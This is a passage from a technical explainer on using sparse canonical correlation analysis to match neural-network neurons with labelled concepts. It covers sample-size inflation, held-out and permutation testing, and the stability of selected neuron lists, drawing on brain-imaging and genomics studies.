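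Determiner and number tags needed as few as 10 neurons, while noun and verb tags needed more. Durrani and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of contexts in which nouns and verbs occur. Some individual neurons were easy to describe. One in RoBERTa had high activations for superlatives such as "biggest" and "deadliest".

### When fitting many concepts together helps

Probes like these need no second set of canonical weights. To see what a joint fit adds, it helps to write out ECCAR's objective for several labels:

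½ tr(B'Σ_X BΣ_Y) − tr(B'Σ_XY) + ρ Σ|B_ij| + constant.

If the labels are uncorrelated and have unit variance, Σ_Y is the identity matrix and the objective splits into a separate lasso for each label. Fitting the labels together then gives the same table B as fitting them separately. The method differs from a set of separate probes only in the later step, which combines the columns of B into pairs of variates.

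Correlated labels change B itself. Suppose cows usually appear on grass, so the two labels correlate at 0.5. Suppose also that a layer has a neuron that follows the grass label exactly but no neuron for cows. A separate lasso for cows, with a penalty of 0.2, gives the grass neuron a coefficient of 0.3 and so puts it on the list for cows. ECCAR with the same penalty gives the neuron coefficients of 0.8 for grass and 0 for cows, because the grass label already accounts for the neuron's correlation with cows. Regressing the neuron on both labels would also show that it follows grass rather than cows, so an analyst does not strictly need CCA for this.

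CCA has a clearer advantage when neurons respond to a combination of labels. If a neuron responds equally to two uncorrelated labels, its correlation with each can be no more than 0.71, but its correlation with their sum can reach 1. If a variate correlates at 0.3 with each of ten uncorrelated labels, the best combination of those labels correlates with it at 0.95. Probing each label separately would give ten weak correlations and could easily miss the strong one. The contrast between hardware and operating systems in the newsgroup posts is such a combination, since no single word defines it.

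Combining labels is less helpful to someone who starts with a particular concept. A person looking for dog neurons may get a pair that contrasts dogs and cats with vehicles, and must then work out which neurons relate to dogs. A separate probe for dogs is more direct and can still use several neurons. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that matching several SAE units to one human-labelled concept consistently worked better than one-to-one matching. They tested this on embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv2, a model that learns from pictures alone. Their method groups units for each concept without mixing the labels as CCA does.

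A joint fit can also correct only for labelled concepts. If the table in the cow example had no grass column, ECCAR would be an ordinary lasso for cows and would give the grass neuron the same coefficient of 0.3. Adding a column to Y can therefore remove a neuron from another concept's list, even when the network and the pictures stay the same.

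## How few samples inflate the correlation

Even when neurons and concepts are unrelated, CCA almost always finds a combination of neurons that correlates with a combination of concepts. With few labelled inputs, this correlation can be close to 1. The problem is easiest to see in dense CCA, where an exact calculation is possible.

### Strong correlations from pure noise

Suppose an analyst has one concept and p neurons unrelated to it. After centring, the label's n values form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the weighted sums of the neurons cover p of those dimensions. Since the neurons are unrelated to the label, each dimension captures on average the same share of the label's variance, 1/(n − 1). The expected squared correlation is therefore

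E[R²] = p/(n − 1).

With 100 neurons and 201 inputs, the expected squared correlation from chance alone is 0.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. Each neuron on its own typically has a chance correlation with the label of only about 0.07, positive or negative. CCA sets the signs and sizes of the weights so that all 100 chance correlations add up.

*Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024) gives the exact distribution of such correlations for normally distributed data. For one concept, R² follows a Beta distribution with parameters p/2 and (n − 1 − p)/2. In the example, 95% of noise samples would give a correlation between about 0.63 and 0.77, so noise alone would almost always produce a high value. Once p reaches n − 1, the neurons generally cover every dimension, so they fit any label perfectly, including a random one.

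Adding concepts makes this worse, because CCA can then adjust the weights on both sides. Let a = p/(n − 1) and b = q/(n − 1). In large tables of unrelated variables, the highest canonical correlation is close to

√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)).

This reaches 1 when a + b = 1. If the neurons and concepts together outnumber n − 1, at least one correlation is exactly 1, even if neither table has that many columns on its own. For 100 neurons, the formulas give these approximate values:

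| Inputs | Noise correlation, 1 concept | Noise correlation, 20 concepts | Inputs per variable, 20 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 201 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.7 |
| 1,001 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 8.3 |
| 6,001 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 50 |

Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulated 500 samples of two sets of unrelated variables, one of 100 and the other of 150, for which the formula gives a canonical correlation of 0.86. They warn that sizeable canonical correlations in large tables do not imply that the two datasets depend on each other.

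The six pictures used earlier are an extreme example. Their first canonical correlation, with three neurons and two concepts, was 0.995. Under the exact distribution, three columns of random numbers in place of the neurons would do at least as well about one time in five, and would reach 0.96 half the time.

Noise can also hide a real relation. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) describes a critical strength for the true correlation. Below it, the highest sample correlation stays at the top of the range that noise alone produces. For 100 neurons, 20 concepts and 201 inputs, the critical strength is about 0.58, so the highest sample correlation would be about 0.89 whether the true correlation were 0 or 0.5.

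### Evidence from brain imaging

The best measurements of this inflation come from studies that match brain scans with behaviour or symptoms. These studies mainly use dense CCA, often after reducing each table to fewer columns with principal component analysis.

Helmer and colleagues generated artificial data with a known true correlation and varied the number of samples and variables. The number of samples per feature mattered most, counting the columns of both tables as features. A typical brain-imaging study has about five samples per feature. At that ratio, noise alone gives a correlation of about 0.6 if the two tables are equally wide. For a true correlation of 0.3, CCA needed about 50 samples per feature to detect the relation reliably and keep the errors in the correlation, weights, variates and loadings below 10%.

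They found the same pattern in real data, using 100 components per table. In the Human Connectome Project, with about 1,000 people, the correlation was still much higher among the people used for fitting than among others. With 20,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, the two correlations converged at about 0.5.

Helmer and colleagues also collected 100 published CCA results from 31 papers. The number of samples per feature alone predicted the reported correlations with an R² of 0.83, even though the studies used different kinds of scans and behavioural measures. Most of the results were compatible with true correlations anywhere from 0 to about 0.5. The reported relations may still be real, but the size of a published correlation is better evidence of how large the study was than of how strong the relation is in the brain.

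Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability test of canonical correlation analysis for studying brain‐behavior relationships*, used groups of 468 people and 50 components for personal and behavioural measures, and varied the number of brain-scan components from 50 to 450. For grey matter volume, the correlation rose from about 0.89 with 50 brain components to 1 with 400. When they removed gender, height and weight, the correlation with 50 brain components fell to about 0.65. Noise alone would give about 0.62 in data of that size.

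The starkest case is an attempt to replicate a study that had used CCA to link brain connections with symptoms of depression and then divided patients into four subtypes. In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis on 187 people with depression or anxiety. They kept the 150 of 37,675 connections that correlated most strongly with any of 17 symptoms, and then ran CCA. The first two correlations were 0.99 and 0.97 in the data used for fitting, but averaged 0.07 and −0.07 in people left out of it.

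Two tables of unrelated data with 187 rows each, one with 150 columns and the other with 17, would give a correlation of about 0.99 even without choosing the connections first. The result therefore contains almost no information about depression. It also doesn't prove that the original finding was wrong, since Dinga and colleagues studied a different group of patients, and the original study had some indirect support from a separate sample.

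Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026), in *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, measured how many people such an analysis needs. Using data from 40,514 people in the UK Biobank, they reduced 162 brain measures and 43 cognitive measures to 20 components each. They fitted CCA on samples of 50 to 20,257 people and tested it on a separate random half of the data, repeating this 100 times for each sample size. With 50 people, the average correlation was 1.00 on the fitting data and −0.03 on the test data. They had first regressed 18 nuisance variables, such as height and blood pressure, out of both tables. This left fewer free dimensions for the 40 components to fit, which probably contributed to the perfect fit.

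The test correlation did not differ reliably from zero until the sample reached 213 people, and it did not exceed the results from shuffled data until the sample reached 487. A sample of 487 is about 12 people per component, far fewer than the 50 samples per feature that Helmer and colleagues recommend for a true correlation of 0.3. That was enough to detect a relation, but measuring it accurately takes more samples. With 487 people, the average test correlation for healthy people was only 0.15, compared with 0.27 at the largest sample size. The number of samples needed also depends on the strength of the relation. For people with a history of psychoactive substance use, the test correlation reached 0.24 with 487 people, while for healthy people it took 1,116 to reach that level.

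Many studies have not checked for inflation. *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders* (Vieira, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 studies that used CCA or partial least squares. It rated 80% at high risk of bias for having fewer than ten samples per feature, and 68% for testing their models only on the data used to fit them.

### Testing on held-out inputs

Measuring the correlation on held-out inputs avoids this inflation. Chance patterns in the inputs used for fitting do not systematically recur in other inputs, so the expected held-out correlation for unrelated tables is zero, however many neurons there are.

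The held-out correlation is usually lower than the true one, because noise in the fitted weights makes them worse than the best possible weights. In simulations by Helmer and colleagues, it was too low by about as much as the fitted correlation was too high. Vieira and colleagues give a mild example of the gap between the two, using 842 people, five brain components and 11 cognitive tests. Even with 52.6 people per variable, the average correlation was 0.28 on the fitting data and 0.21 on the test data.

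A small test set also makes the held-out correlation noisy. For unrelated variates, the correlation on m test inputs typically differs from zero by about 1/√m, which is 0.1 for 100 inputs. The alcohol study by Wu and colleagues had only 46 people, so the difference between its two best held-out correlations could easily be due to chance.

The test inputs must not be used in any earlier step. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 uncorrelated neurons, 201 inputs and a random label, and selects the 20 neurons that correlate most strongly with the label across all the inputs. These neurons will have correlations of about 0.24 with the label by chance. If the analyst then divides the inputs into a fitting set and a test set, the chance correlations will be present in both. The sum of the 20 neurons, with each sign chosen so that the neuron correlates positively with the label, will have a correlation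 of about 0.7 with the label on the "held-out" inputs. If the analyst had selected the neurons on the fitting set alone, the expected correlation on the test set would be zero.

Dinga and colleagues avoided this leak by selecting the 150 connections again within each fitting set. Scaling the data, computing principal components and removing nuisance variables can also leak information, though usually less than selection by label. In their UK Biobank analysis, Wang and colleagues estimated the parameters for all three steps from the fitting data.

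Sparse CCA has one more setting to protect, the strength of the penalty. Nested cross-validation does this with two layers of splitting:

1. Divide the inputs into, say, five parts and set one aside.
2. Use ordinary cross-validation within the other four parts to choose the penalty, repeating any selection of neurons inside each split.
3. Fit the method on all four parts with that penalty, and compute the correlation on the part set aside.
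4. Repeat this for each of the five parts and average the correlations.

The five rounds may choose different penalties and neurons, so the average across rounds measures how well the whole procedure works rather than how good any one list of neurons is.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test compares the observed correlation with what the same procedure finds in shuffled data, as the software of Witten and colleagues does when choosing a penalty. Shuffling the rows of one table breaks the link between neurons and concepts but keeps the correlations within each table. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the usual formula for the p-value from B shuffles:

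p-value = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as high as the real one)/(B + 1).

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

As with held-out testing, the analyst has to repeat every step, here on each shuffled dataset. Dinga and colleagues shuffled the symptoms 1,999 times and selected 150 connections again after each shuffle. Their correlation of 0.99 had a p-value of 0.64, so most shuffled datasets gave a correlation at least as high. A standard formula that ignored the selection gave a p-value below 0.0001 for the same data.

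The permutation test also works when the fit is perfect. When Yang and colleagues used 450 brain components, the correlation was 1 but never significant, because the shuffled data also gave 1. A significant correlation can still be inflated. With enough inputs, the result can be highly significant when the true correlation is 0.1 and the fitted one is 0.2. An analyst therefore needs the permutation test to judge whether there is a relation and the held-out correlation to judge its strength.

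Correlations found in a neural network can also be compared with those found in an untrained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper reproduces the effect in a copy of BERT with random weights. On 300 film-review sentences, some components of its activations correlated with positive or negative sentiment at p < 0.05. These correlations were weak, and correcting for the number of tests would probably remove them.

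Other signals in untrained networks are real. The same paper trained linear probes for sentiment on 1,000 sentences and tested them on held-out ones. Every layer of the trained BERT did clearly better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 copies with random weights. Random layers pass on some information about the words in a sentence, and words reveal sentiment. Shuffling the labels tests whether the activations carry any information about a concept, while comparison with an untrained network helps to show whether that information comes from training.

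### Labelled inputs, rare concepts and tokens

Brain scans are expensive, but a network can easily produce activations for a million inputs, so labels are usually the scarce resource. Extra unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of Σ_X, the covariances among the neurons, but only labelled inputs improve the estimate of Σ_XY, the covariances between neurons and concepts. At 50 samples per feature, a layer with 4,096 neurons and 20 concepts would need about 206,000 labelled inputs. This is feasible with a large collection of labelled pictures or with word counts, but not when a person has to judge each input for the study.

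Brain researchers often use principal components to reduce the number of columns. This is less useful for matching neurons, because an l1 penalty would then select components rather than neurons.

Rare concepts need even more inputs. Suppose a neuron's average activation is one standard deviation higher when a concept is present. The correlation is about 0.45 if the concept applies to half the inputs, but only 0.10 if it applies to 1%. The correlation from noise alone is the same in both cases, since p/(n − 1) does not depend on how common the label is. With 100 neurons, this noise correlation falls to 0.45 at about 500 inputs and to 0.10 at about 10,000.

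Having few samples also makes held-out tests less reliable. A concept that appears in 1% of 2,000 inputs has 20 positive cases. If the analyst divides the inputs at random into ten parts, each part has two positive cases on average, and about one part in eight has none. Spreading the positive cases evenly gives every part two, which is still very few. Collecting extra positive cases helps more, though it also raises the correlation by making the concept more common in the data.

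For language models, the rows of X are often tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model processes. Tokens from one document share a topic, an author and much of their context, so they are not independent samples. Bykhovskaya and Gorin note that the theory allows only a slight relaxation of independence between samples. If N tokens come from documents of m tokens each, a rough effective sample size for the correlation between one neuron and one concept is

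N_eff = N/(1 + (m − 1)r_x r_y),

where r_x is the correlation between the neuron's activations on two tokens from the same document, and r_y is the same for the label. With 100 documents of 500 tokens, r_x = 0.3 and r_y = 0.5, the 50,000 tokens are worth about 660 independent ones. If the label describes the whole document, r_y is 1 and the figure falls to about 330.

The analyst should keep all of a document's tokens in either the fitting set or the test set. Otherwise, the method can score well on the test set by fitting features of particular documents that appear in both. Shuffling should also keep documents intact, for example by exchanging document-level labels between whole documents. Shuffling single tokens would destroy the similarity within documents and underestimate the noise.

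The same applies to frames from one video or positions in one picture. In the speech study by Pasad and colleagues, recordings of the same word shared their part-of-speech and sense labels, so the number of different words is a better guide to the sample size than the number of recordings.

### How far the l1 penalty helps

An l1 penalty reduces overfitting because most accidental correlations are too small to give a neuron nonzero weight. With 201 inputs and 100 neurons unrelated to a single concept, dense CCA reaches a correlation of about 0.7 with that concept, while the best single neuron reaches only about 0.19. With 1,000 neurons, the dense fit is perfect, while the best single neuron reaches 0.24.

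Some inflation remains because the method searches through many candidates. If there are also 20 concepts to choose from, the best of the 20,000 possible pairs has a correlation of about 0.29. The search inflates the correlation more when it selects more neurons. In the earlier example, 20 neurons selected from 10,000 reached about 0.7 on a random label, so selecting only a few neurons doesn't prevent inflation if there are enough candidates. Counting only the selected neurons when computing samples per feature would hide this, because that example has about ten inputs for every selected neuron but only one for every 50 neurons searched.

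The penalty also makes the results worse when the true weights are not sparse, because it removes neurons that carry part of the signal. Helmer and colleagues tested a common sparse method only briefly, and found that its advantage over ordinary CCA may depend on the true pattern of weights. Sparse CCA may need fewer samples than their figure of 50 per feature when only a few neurons matter, so that figure is not a rule for sparse CCA.

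Choosing the penalty on the same data used to report the correlation brings back some of the overfitting. If an analyst tries ten penalties and reports the best held-out correlation, selecting the highest value inflates the result. With ten unrelated candidates and 100 test inputs, the highest correlation would average about 0.15 even if every true correlation were zero. Neighbouring penalties select similar neurons, so the inflation is usually smaller. The outer layer of nested cross-validation removes it, as does a separate test set used only once. In a permutation test, the analyst has to choose the penalty again for every shuffled copy, or the p-value will be too small.

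## Whether the same neurons are selected in new samples

A held-out correlation measures how well the variates match on new inputs, not whether the analysis would select the same neurons in a new sample. Many different sets of neurons can produce almost the same variate, so the correlation can stay steady while the selection changes. Such changes matter a great deal to someone who plans to study the selected neurons, though they hardly matter for predicting a label.

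### Two near-duplicate neurons

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 each have a true correlation of 0.6 with a concept and a correlation of 0.999 with each other. An analyst fits a lasso with a penalty of 0.2. If neuron 1 happens to have the higher correlation with the concept in the sample, the lasso keeps neuron 2 as well only if its correlation is lower by less than about

(1 − 0.999) × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.0004.

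With 200 inputs, sampling error typically makes the two correlations differ by about 0.0025. The lasso therefore keeps only neuron 1 in about 44% of samples, only neuron 2 in another 44%, and both in the rest. The held-out correlation is about 0.6 every time.

More inputs help, but the lasso can need a lot of them. With 20,000 inputs, it keeps both neurons in about 89% of samples. If the neurons correlated at 0.9999 instead, it would need 200,000 inputs to keep both as often.

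Versions of sparse CCA differ in how they treat near-duplicate neurons. In *Grouping effects of sparse CCA models in variable selection*, Liu, Long and Shen (2020) compared a standard version with the simplified version that Witten's method uses. The standard version limits the variance of each variate, while the simplified version limits the length of each weight vector. For two identical neurons, the standard version only requires the weights to add up to 1, so (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) are equally good solutions. In the simplified version with an l1 bound of √2 or more, the only solution is (0.71, 0.71). A tighter bound of 1.25 permits unequal weights, but each must be at least 0.29, so both neurons are still selected.

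Soft-thresholding gives near-duplicate neurons similar weights because their covariances with the concept variate are nearly the same. Liu and colleagues prove that when two neurons have non-zero weights of the same sign, the weights differ by at most an amount proportional to √((1 − r)/2), where r is the neurons' correlation.

One simulation had 1,000 samples and about 2,000 variables in 20 groups of identical variables, five of which were relevant. The standard version gave large weights to a few arbitrary members of a group and weights near zero to the rest. The simplified version gave all members of a group the same weight, though it sometimes selected whole irrelevant groups. The two lists of selected variables looked very different, but their correlations on test data were 0.990 and 0.985.

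They found the same pattern in brain scans and genetic data from 757 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease. The standard version selected one or very few variants from each relevant gene, while the simplified version selected clusters of variants. Of 116 brain measurements, the standard version kept about 20 and the simplified one more than 60. Here the shorter lists also had a higher average test correlation, about 0.49 compared with 0.37. Keeping near-duplicates together can make a list more repeatable, but it doesn't make up for ignoring the correlations in the rest of the calculation.

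### Measuring the overlap between lists

Selection stability is the degree to which the support stays the same in new samples. An analyst can estimate it by running the whole procedure on several subsamples and comparing the supports. Raw overlap is misleading for long lists, because two random lists of 500 neurons from a layer of 1,000 share 250 on average. For lists of k neurons out of p, the expected overlap by chance is k²/p, which gives a corrected score:

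stability = (average overlap − k²/p) / (k − k²/p).

The score is 1 if all the lists are identical and averages 0 if they are random. Suppose three subsamples of data from a layer of 1,000 neurons give lists of ten neurons each, and the three pairs of lists share 7, 6 and 8 neurons. The average overlap is 7 and the chance overlap is 0.1, so the score is 6.9/9.9, or about 0.70. Two lists of 500 that share 280 neurons would score only 30/250, or 0.12, because two random lists of that size would share 250 on average.

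An l1 penalty often gives lists of different lengths. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, proposed a measure that allows for this. With M subsamples, let f_j be the share of them in which the method selects neuron j, and let k̄ be the average length of the lists. Then

stability = 1 − [M/(M − 1)] · Σ_j f_j(1 − f_j) / [k̄(1 − k̄/p)].

In the example with three lists, suppose five neurons appear on all three lists, six appear on exactly two, and three appear on only one. The first five add nothing to the sum, and the other nine add 2/9 each, for a total of 2. The score is 1 − (1.5 × 2)/9.9 = 0.70, the same as before.

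The choice of subsamples affects the score. Two random half-samples share about half of their inputs, so their lists agree more than lists from separate samples of that size would. Splitting the data into two halves avoids this overlap, but each half is still smaller than the full sample and may give a less stable list.

Near-duplicates can also make the score too low. If one subsample selects only neuron 1 and another selects only neuron 2, the score is about zero, even though the two neurons carry almost the same signal. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem. A simple option is to group near-duplicates first and compute the overlap between the selected groups, which gives a score of 1 in this case. Reporting both scores would show whether the lists differ only by swaps between similar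 neurons.

A high stability score doesn't show that the selected neurons represent the concept. If cows appear on grass in every subsample, the analysis may select the same grass neuron for cows every time.

### When ECCAR finds the right neurons

Wu and colleagues prove that ECCAR can recover the supports of the true canonical directions exactly. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed samples and enough of them. It also needs three conditions:

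1. The true weights are sparse, with only s_u neurons and s_v concepts involved.
2. Neurons outside the true support correlate only weakly with those inside it, and the same holds for concepts.
3. Every neuron and concept in the true support has a strong enough signal. Its row or column in the true version of the table B must have a length of at least the order of √(s_u·s_v·log(p + q)/n).

The first two conditions keep false neurons off the list, and the third ensures that the method misses no true ones.

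The second condition is very strict. If every column has unit variance, it fails if even one neuron outside the true support has a correlation of 1/(2√(s_u·s_v)) or more with a neuron inside it. This limit is about 0.11 for ten neurons and two concepts, and many layers probably contain pairs that exceed it. For example, a noisy copy of a true neuron that adds no information of its own lies outside the true support, and its correlation with the original could be 0.9 or more. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so ECCAR may still select the right neurons when the condition fails, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

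The number of inputs required depends on the goal. To estimate the table B accurately, the theorem asks for

n ≥ c·s_u·s_v·log(p + q).

To exclude all false neurons and concepts, it asks for

n ≥ c·(s_u + s_v)·s_u·s_v·log(p + q).

The second requirement is larger because an estimate can be accurate overall and still contain many small false weights. The table shows the results of both formulas for a layer of 4,096 neurons and 50 labels, with two concepts in the true support.

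| Goal | 10 true neurons | 1,000 true neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the weights | 170 × c | 17,000 × c |
| Exclude false neurons and concepts | 2,000 × c | 17 million × c |

The constant c is unknown and may differ between the two rows, so these figures compare the difficulty of the cases and are not sample sizes. Going from 10 to 1,000 true neurons makes estimation 100 times as demanding and excluding false neurons more than 8,000 times as demanding. Adding irrelevant neurons raises the difficulty much less, because the size of the layer enters the formulas only through a logarithm. Doubling the layer to 8,192 neurons raises all four figures by about 8%.

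The third condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of true neurons, s_u, grows. The minimum signal required of each neuron rises in proportion to √s_u, while each neuron's share of a fixed total signal, if split evenly, falls in proportion to 1/√s_u. With 100 times as many neurons, each has a tenth of the signal, and the minimum is ten times higher.

### The conflict between sparsity and stability

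Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, prove more generally that "a sparse algorithm cannot be stable and vice versa". They use a strict definition called uniform stability, which measures how much a model's loss on a test input can change when one input is removed from the data and the model is refitted. The stability bound is the largest such change over all datasets, removed inputs and test inputs. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n for ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, but doesn't shrink for the lasso, where n is the number of inputs in the dataset.

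The proof for the lasso, in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), also relies on duplicates. In terms of neurons, it goes as follows:

1. Take a layer and add an exact copy of every neuron, so that the activation matrix has two identical halves.
2. Add one input with a label of 0, on which every neuron in the first half is at zero but the copies are active.
3. Fit the lasso. A solution that uses only the first half predicts 0 for the added input, which is correct, and no other solution is better.
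4. Remove the added input. The two halves are now identical on all the remaining inputs, so a solution that uses only the copies is equally good.
5. Test this second solution on the removed input. The copies are active there, so the prediction can be far from 0.

The proof uses data that make this last error as large as possible. Collecting more inputs does not reduce the worst case, because a larger dataset can contain the same duplicates.

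The theorem concerns worst-case prediction error and doesn't measure changes in the support, although a change of support causes the error in this proof. It doesn't rule out stable lists of neurons on typical data, especially if no two neurons are near-duplicates. It is also compatible with the guarantee for ECCAR, whose second condition excludes noisy copies outside the support. *Robust Regression and Lasso* itself proves that, under suitable conditions, the lasso's predictions approach the best possible ones as the sample grows.

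The result for the lasso applies to ECCAR when there is only one concept, since ECCAR is then a lasso. The same proof would not work for Witten's method, which would split the weight between each neuron and its copy instead of choosing one. A sparse method can't guarantee stability on every dataset, so it is worth measuring stability on the data being analysed.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned repeated subsampling into a way of choosing variables. It works with almost any selection method:

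1. Draw many random subsamples, each containing half of the inputs.
2. Run the selection method on each one.
3. For every neuron, compute the share of subsamples in which the method selected it.
4. Keep the neurons whose share reaches a threshold π.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 and 100 subsamples, which *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) considers sufficient in most situations. They also prove a limit on the expected number of false selections, V:

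E[V] ≤ k²/((2π − 1)p),

where k is the average number of neurons selected per subsample. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, an average of 20 selections and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 400/800, or half a false neuron on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises it to two.

The bound assumes that the selection method does no worse than guessing and that all false neurons are equally likely to be selected. The second assumption is doubtful for a network, because a false neuron that correlates with a true one is more likely to be selected than the others. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids this problem by not dividing variables into true and false. Its method draws pairs of subsamples with no inputs in common, and limits the expected number of selected variables that the original method would rarely choose on a subsample. This guarantees something about repeatability, which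 is closer to what subsampling can measure.

Stability selection can exclude both neurons in a near-duplicate pair. In the earlier example with 200 inputs, the lasso selects each of the two neurons in about 56% of samples, with or without the other. If the analyst has 400 inputs and draws half-samples of 200, a threshold of 0.9 would exclude both neurons in roughly 70% of datasets, even though the lasso selects at least one of them in every half-sample.

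Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, call this "vote splitting". They prove that, given two equally good noisy copies of an unobserved signal, the lasso tends to select one of them, each with equal probability, and then add a different signal before the second copy. The proof covers a simple case with normally distributed data and copies that become less noisy as the sample grows.

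They also simulated 200 observations of 100 variables. Ten were noisy copies of one strong signal, each with a 0.9 correlation to it. Another ten had weaker effects of their own, and 80 were noise. Any of the copies would have predicted better than any other variable, but stability selection ranked them below many of the weaker variables. For most list lengths, it predicted worse than the plain lasso.

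To fix this, Faletto and Bien count clusters instead of single variables. The analyst groups highly correlated neurons into clusters and records how often the lasso selects at least one member of each. In the example with two near-duplicates, the pair would get a share of 100%. The final model then uses the average of each important cluster as one variable, and members that the lasso selected more often can have more weight. Faletto and Bien show that the guarantees of ordinary stability selection also hold for clusters.

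### Stability selection with two tables

Pusa and Rousu (2024), in *Stable biomarker discovery in multi-omics data via canonical correlation analysis*, applied stability selection to sparse CCA. Their method, StabilityCCA, selects variables in both tables, which here would be neurons and concepts:

1. Split the inputs randomly in half 50 times, which gives 100 subsamples.
2. Choose a sequence of 100 pairs of l1 bounds, from (1, 1), the sparsest, to (√p, √q), which imposes no sparsity. The sequence contains more values at the sparse end.
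3. Run sparse CCA on every subsample with every pair of bounds, a total of 10,000 fits.
4. For each neuron and concept, compute the share of subsamples in which its weight is non-zero at each pair of bounds.
5. Average these shares over the 100 pairs of bounds to get a stability score between 0 and 1.
6. Keep either the k variables with the highest scores or all variables above a threshold.
7. Run CCA again on the selected variables, without further sparsity.

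Averaging over penalties keeps the ranking from depending on a single one. A variable with a score near 1 is selected even when the penalty is very strict. The user still has to choose k or the threshold, which Pusa and Rousu did by cross-validation. The error bound of Meinshausen and Bühlmann is of no use here because the sequence includes fits that keep every variable.

Pusa and Rousu tested StabilityCCA with two versions of sparse CCA, Witten's method and one that accounts for correlations within each table. They measured stability with a chance-corrected score like the one defined above. Their simulations had only 50 training samples, with 10 relevant variables in one table and 15 in the other. The two tables had 20 and 60 columns in the smallest simulations and 100 and 300 in the largest.

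When a single hidden factor linked the tables, StabilityCCA made both versions more stable and better at identifying the relevant variables, with little change in the held-out correlation. In a second set of simulations, where the relevant variables were equally correlated, StabilityCCA still made the lists more stable for the version that uses correlations, but it always lowered the held-out correlation and in some cases was worse at identifying the relevant variables. For Witten's method, keeping the top k variables gave less stable lists than the original method in the sparser cases of these simulations.

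They then used data on gut bacteria from 220 people, most of whom had an inflammatory bowel disease. One table had 466 chemical measurements, and the other had either 201 bacterial species or 2,113 enzymes. They repeatedly drew training sets of 100 people and tested on 100 others. For the version that uses correlations, StabilityCCA made selection much more stable and changed the held-out correlation little.

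Witten's method was already much more stable on the species data, perhaps because it keeps correlated variables together, as Liu and colleagues found. StabilityCCA with a threshold made it less stable, while keeping the top k variables gave the most stable lists. On the enzyme data, Witten's method was not stable on its own. It had lower held-out correlations than the other version on both datasets, including the species data, where it was more stable.

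These scores probably overstate how stable the lists would be in new groups of people, because two random training sets of 100 from the same 220 people share about 45 people on average. The most useful result for choosing a list's length may be that ten variables captured most of the held-out correlation, and using more than 50 added very little.

### Fixing the number of neurons

Part of the variation between lists comes from their length, since an l1 penalty can keep five neurons in one sample and fifty in another. *TOSCCA* (Senar, van de Wiel and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the method mentioned earlier, lets the user fix the number of non-zero weights on each side. It updates the two sides in turn, as Witten's algorithm does, but sets each soft-threshold so that exactly the requested number of variables remains.

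Senar and colleagues report that shorter lists were subsets of longer ones in their simulations and in real data, as long as the number of variables on the other side stayed the same. This makes sense, because for a given concept variate, the ten neurons with the highest covariances are always among the top twenty. It helps an analyst who wants to start with five neurons and add more. They call this property selection stability, but it concerns lists of different lengths from the same data, so it gives little information about whether a new sample would produce the same five neurons.

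TOSCCA separated the three true pairs in simulated data with 100 samples, 2,500 variables in one table and 500 in the other. On the same data, Witten's method repeatedly selected the strongest signal. Both algorithms started from random weights, which may have put Witten's method at a disadvantage because it was designed to start from a singular vector.

In a second comparison, Senar and colleagues used 737 cancer cell lines, with measurements of 49,386 genes and 320 drug responses. They set TOSCCA to select 100 genes and 20 drugs. Witten's method, tuned by cross-validation, selected 800 genes and seven drugs, and its later pairs contained nearly the same variables as the first. Senar and colleagues reported similar repetition when Witten's method started from a singular vector. Similar lists for different pairs can therefore mean that the method has found one relation several times, so they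 are not a sign of stability either.

TOSCCA treats the neurons as uncorrelated, so it would usually rank two near-duplicates next to each other. If the cut-off fell between them, a small change in the sample could swap one for the other, even with the number of selected neurons fixed.

### Keeping correlated neurons together

An elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty to the lasso, reduces this problem. In the example with two near-duplicates, the lasso dropped the weaker neuron if the correlations differed by more than 0.0004. With a ridge penalty that adds 0.1 to each neuron's variance, they would have to differ by more than about 0.037. That is nearly 15 times the typical sampling difference with 200 inputs, so the elastic net would keep both neurons in practically every sample. Group penalties can have a similar effect.

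Another approach is to cluster the neurons before running sparse CCA. Faletto and Bien describe two common ways to represent each cluster. One keeps only the member that correlates best with the label, which gives a short list, but sampling error can change which neuron is kept. The other averages the members. In their simulation, ten noisy copies of a hidden signal each had a correlation of 0.9 with it, while the average of all ten would have a correlation of about 0.99. The l1 penalty then selects clusters, and the analyst can list every neuron in each. Clustering needs only activations, so it can also use unlabelled inputs.

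The best method may also depend on how much the neurons correlate. *Benchmarking Sparse Variable Selection Methods for Genomic Data Analyses* (Kollipara, Maiti and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for regression with many more variables than samples, and found that none was best in every simulation. The lasso was among the best at avoiding false selections when variables were uncorrelated, but not when they were correlated. SuSiE, a Bayesian method, was among the best with correlated variables, though the lasso scored better than SuSiE on a measure that also counts missed variables.

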